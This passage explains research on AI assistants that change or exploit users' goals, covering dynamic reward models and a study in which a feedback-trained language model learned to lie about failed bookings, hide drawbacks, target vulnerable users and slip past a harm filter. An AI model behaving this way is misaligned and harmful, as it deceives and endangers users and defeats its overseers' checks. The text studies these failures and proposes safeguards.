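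Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign correct probabilities to what they can't see. People in ordinary kitchens and offices don't know the policy, so they would take the false graphics machine at face value.

### Whose goal counts

When the assistant can change the person's goal, the builder has to decide which goal to score the assistant by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such situations as a *dynamic reward MDP*. Its transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of both the next state and the person's next reward parameters. These parameters cover anything that affects how the person judges events, including their beliefs and emotions.

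In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's judgment at that moment, the best plan over three or more steps is to convert him, since the later ratings outweigh the first. No plan is best under both Bob's initial reward function and the one he has as a believer.

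Adding the changing goal to the state, as in the earlier model of a person who switches drinks, makes the goal's changes predictable but doesn't settle which version of the goal the reward function should use. The current goal is the obvious choice, but using it leads the assistant to convert Bob. This choice was harmless in the earlier model only because the assistant couldn't affect the probability of a switch.

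Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The table applies them to the kitchen, assuming that tea is worth 2 to someone who wants coffee and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Rule for scoring | Best plan in the kitchen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at each moment | Persuade | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final goal | Persuade | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial goal | Make tea | Can hold people to goals they have given up |
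| Goals they would have had without the assistant | Make tea | Gives up on helping people improve their goals, and can still reward influence |
| Goal at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how goals develop | Make tea | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Goal at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Make tea | Limits what the assistant can do, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
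| One goal chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| No plan may be worse than doing nothing under any goal the person could come to have | Serve coffee | Often allows only doing nothing |

The last rule is meant to be the most cautious, but here it gives coffee to a person who wants tea. Someone who wanted coffee would value tea at 2 − 4 = −2, which is worse than nothing, so the rule excludes making tea, even though this person would want coffee only if the assistant persuaded them to. Serving coffee at once is acceptable under both goals, and better under both than persuading first, so the assistant serves coffee at once.

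Scoring by the initial goal doesn't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial goal pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy at every step.

A builder can't tell from the mathematics alone which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues replace the story about Bob with one about Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. The states, actions, rewards and transitions stay the same, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. The builder therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, using facts about the situation that the model leaves out.

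### How far ahead the planner looks

Shortening the planning horizon removes some reasons to influence people. If persuasion takes a week, a planner that looks one day ahead can't use it. A short horizon can also make quick persuasion worth less than the alternative. Suppose that talking the person into coffee lowers the reward by 6 instead of 1, but they still want coffee on later mornings. Over one morning, scored by the current goal, persuasion is worth 4 and making tea is worth 6. Over two mornings, persuasion is worth 14 and making tea is worth 12.

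Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible goals, deterministic transitions and no way back to the first goal. If changing the person's goal leads to a higher long-run average reward than any plan could achieve without changing it, then scoring each step by the goal the person has at that step favors influence once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon can also make things worse, because the planner leaves out harm that comes later. Clickbait gets clicks right away but later lowers people's trust in the recommendations, and only a planner with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

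### Language models trained on approval

Developers can train a language model directly on users' ratings, which makes the user's approval the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what this can lead to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected the best and worst rated conversations and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

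In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to rate the model poorly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this second setting is unrealistic.

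They also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behavior. In therapy-like conversations, most simulated users rated good advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize these users from the conversation and encouraged only them. The table-carrying robot also estimates how a person will respond to pressure, but it uses the estimate to decide when to give in. This model learned to use the same kind of inference to find the people most open to harm.

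This targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

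The study involved no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward harmful replies. It therefore shows that models can learn to exploit such an incentive, but not how often this happens in deployed products. The models are old and small, though the problem also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study with real people, in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about whether answers were correct.

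### Safeguards

One safeguard is to fix the goal for each episode and score the assistant by the goal the person had at the start. In the kitchen, this lowers the value of persuasion from 9 to 1. But the assistant still has to infer that initial goal, and its own persuasion can distort the evidence. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 for tea, praises the coffee, and hears "coffee, then". If the assistant models this as an ordinary answer, correct nine times in ten, the probability of tea falls to 0.14. If the praise leads 80% of tea drinkers to say "coffee", the probability should be 0.57. Training that scored the assistant by the first figure would reward persuasion as if it were accurate inference.

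The builder also has to decide when an episode ends. Long episodes make people wait before a real change of mind counts. If saying "actually, coffee" immediately starts a new episode, the planner must not add up rewards across the two episodes, or it can again gain reward by persuading the person to want something else.

Another safeguard is to limit which kinds of influence the planner may use. A ban on all influence would exclude useful remarks such as "the tea is on the right now", so a builder could allow accurate information and advice the person can ignore, forbid false displays, and penalize changes in the person's goal beyond those that would have happened anyway. The penalty requires estimating how the goal would have changed without the assistant, which is hard. Narrow limits also leave gaps, like the one the booking model found when the filter stopped it from lying.

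The third safeguard is a reward that doesn't depend on what the person reports. In the booking task, the developer could check whether a ticket exists instead of asking whether the user is happy. The assistant would then get no reward for falsely claiming success. It would also get none for talking the user out of the trip, as long as the score was still based on the original request. If the score was based on the user's final wishes, a user who had been talked out of the trip would count as satisfied without a ticket. Advice about a personal problem has no such outcome to check, so the developer has to rely more on limiting how the assistant may influence people.
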